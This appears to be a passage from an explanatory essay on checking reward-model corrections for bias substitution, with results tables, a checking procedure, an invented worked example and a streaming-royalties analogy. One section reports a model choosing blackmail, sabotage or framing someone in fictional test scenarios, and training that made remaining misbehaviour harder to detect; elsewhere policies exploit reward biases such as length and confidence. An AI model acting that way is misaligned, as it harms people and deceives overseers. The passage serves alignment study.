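| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

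Calibration turned a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones in all three Skywork models. The probe brought the correlation closer to zero in every model and improved the choices of four. AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices got worse, with the largest loss in the table, even though the probe removed most of its slight preference for short answers. The tests didn't track other features, so they can't show whether overcorrection or substitution caused the loss.

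The comparison is somewhat unfair to calibration because Lamparth and colleagues didn't tune its strength for each reward model. Calibration's win rates all lie within two points of 50%, whereas Huang and colleagues reported gains of roughly 7 to 9.5 points when they trained policies on calibrated rewards. Lamparth and Fein also helped develop the probe that came out ahead, which makes the AllenAI result more persuasive, since it counts against their own method.

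Their survey of 30 published corrections finds the same gap in the evidence. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, although for two of these, the calibration and the probe, the evidence comes from the new tests. Another twelve improved the trained policy's outputs, but the papers didn't report enough about other features to rule out substitution. For the remaining thirteen, the papers didn't measure or isolate the effect on quality. None of the papers measured confidence in the policy's outputs. These gaps don't mean that the corrections failed, and the twelve that improved outputs may well have succeeded.

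### Training on cases like the test

A correction can also pass a test because training covered very similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime when a fictional scenario gave it a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on responses that refused the unethical option.

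Training on responses to scenarios like the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader audit. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect.

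In a very different dataset, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. A model trained on 3 million tokens of this data did as well on the original test as one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it did better on the audit. The two datasets differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show exactly why the advice data generalised.

The original fault survived in situations unlike the test. Kutasov and colleagues don't report that another fault grew, so this isn't bias substitution. A developer who tries to fix padding by training on padded maths answers could likewise leave it in conversations, and would need to test the model on those too.

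### A procedure for checking a correction

The steps below adapt Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations for a developer who has an old reward and a corrected one.

1. Choose the features to track before training. Length, confidence and sycophancy are the minimum, and formatting and refusals are sensible additions. Choose a measure of correctness that doesn't depend on the reward model, and set aside one test that will play no part in tuning the correction.
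2. Train one policy on each reward from the same starting model, with the same β and number of steps. If that costs too much, sample many answers from the starting model and let each reward pick the best.
3. Compare what the two policies, or the two sets of picks, actually say. Measure every chosen feature, and have people or an independent judge compare the answers without knowing which reward produced them.
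4. Repeat the comparison from a starting model of a different family.
5. Decide using limits set in advance. If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction before abandoning it.

Sampling takes less compute than training, but it can't reveal a habit that appears in none of the sampled answers, or one that spreads to new prompts during training, as the goblins did. It is most useful for rejecting corrections early.

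The developer should also report the spread of the scores before and after the correction. Shrinking the scores has the same effect as raising β, so a policy may look less biased only because training changed it less.

Each reward needs several runs because results vary between them. At λ = 8, four runs gave a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for TriviaQA accuracy, even though each policy answered 1,000 questions. With that much variation, narrowing the interval to three points either side would take about 60 runs, and adding questions would barely help. A developer needs far fewer runs to reject a correction that lowers accuracy by 15 points than to rule out a three-point loss.

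### A worked decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to add a length penalty and tests it on two starting models, A and B. The developer estimates from repeated runs that differences of up to three percentage points could be due to chance, and decides in advance to reject any larger loss of accuracy.

| Measure | A, old reward | A, full penalty | B, old reward | B, full penalty | B, half penalty |
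|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 420 | 310 | 450 | 300 | 365 |
| Correct answers | 71% | 70% | 68% | 61% | 67% |
| Stated confidence | 76% | 77% | 75% | 82% | 76% |
| Correct answers given up when challenged | 22% | 23% | 25% | 24% | 25% |
| Readers prefer it to the old policy | | 56% | | 54% | 55% |

For model A, the full penalty looks like a success. Answers are a quarter shorter, readers prefer them, and no other measure moves by more than three points. For model B, readers also prefer the new answers, but accuracy falls by seven points and confidence rises by seven. If accuracy matters most to the developer, this is harmful substitution. The readers' votes don't outweigh that loss because, as Lamparth and colleagues note from earlier research, people are less likely to notice errors in assertive text.

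The half penalty passes every check on model B and still removes 85 tokens. If both models must use the same reward, the developer should also test the half penalty on model A. The test held back at the start then provides a final check, because the developer has used the other results to choose the penalty's strength.

Tracking more features also produces more false alarms. With four independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^4$, or about 19%. A surprising change in a single feature is therefore a reason to repeat the runs before rejecting the correction. Even if no tracked feature changes unexpectedly, the bias could have moved to a feature that wasn't tracked.

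### Checking a change in streaming royalties

Suppose a streaming service plans to pay by the second instead of by the stream. It can recalculate payments from last year's listening data, its equivalent of an audit set. Like the simulations of user-centric payment, this recalculation can't show what artists would release under the new rule.

For that, the service would need two groups of artists paid under different rules, such as the two royalty pools proposed earlier. It would have to record the length of every new track, the time before the singing starts, the time before the first chorus, the number of tracks per release, and any fake streams it detected. Fake streams matter because a payment rule can unexpectedly increase fraud, as a stream minimum did in one model.

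The service would also need a measure of quality that doesn't affect payment under either rule. It could ask listeners to rate new songs without telling them which pool the artist was in, or count how many people search for a song again a year later. Searches are less reliable, because famous artists attract more of them, so the service would have to compare each artist with their own earlier releases.

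In streaming, the equivalent of a second starting model could be a different country or genre. If a service paid by the second, pop artists with three-minute songs might write longer endings, while ambient musicians, whose listeners often leave the music playing, might add an hour. If only the pop results looked good, the service would have a reason to limit the new rule to pop or to cap the number of seconds it pays for per play.
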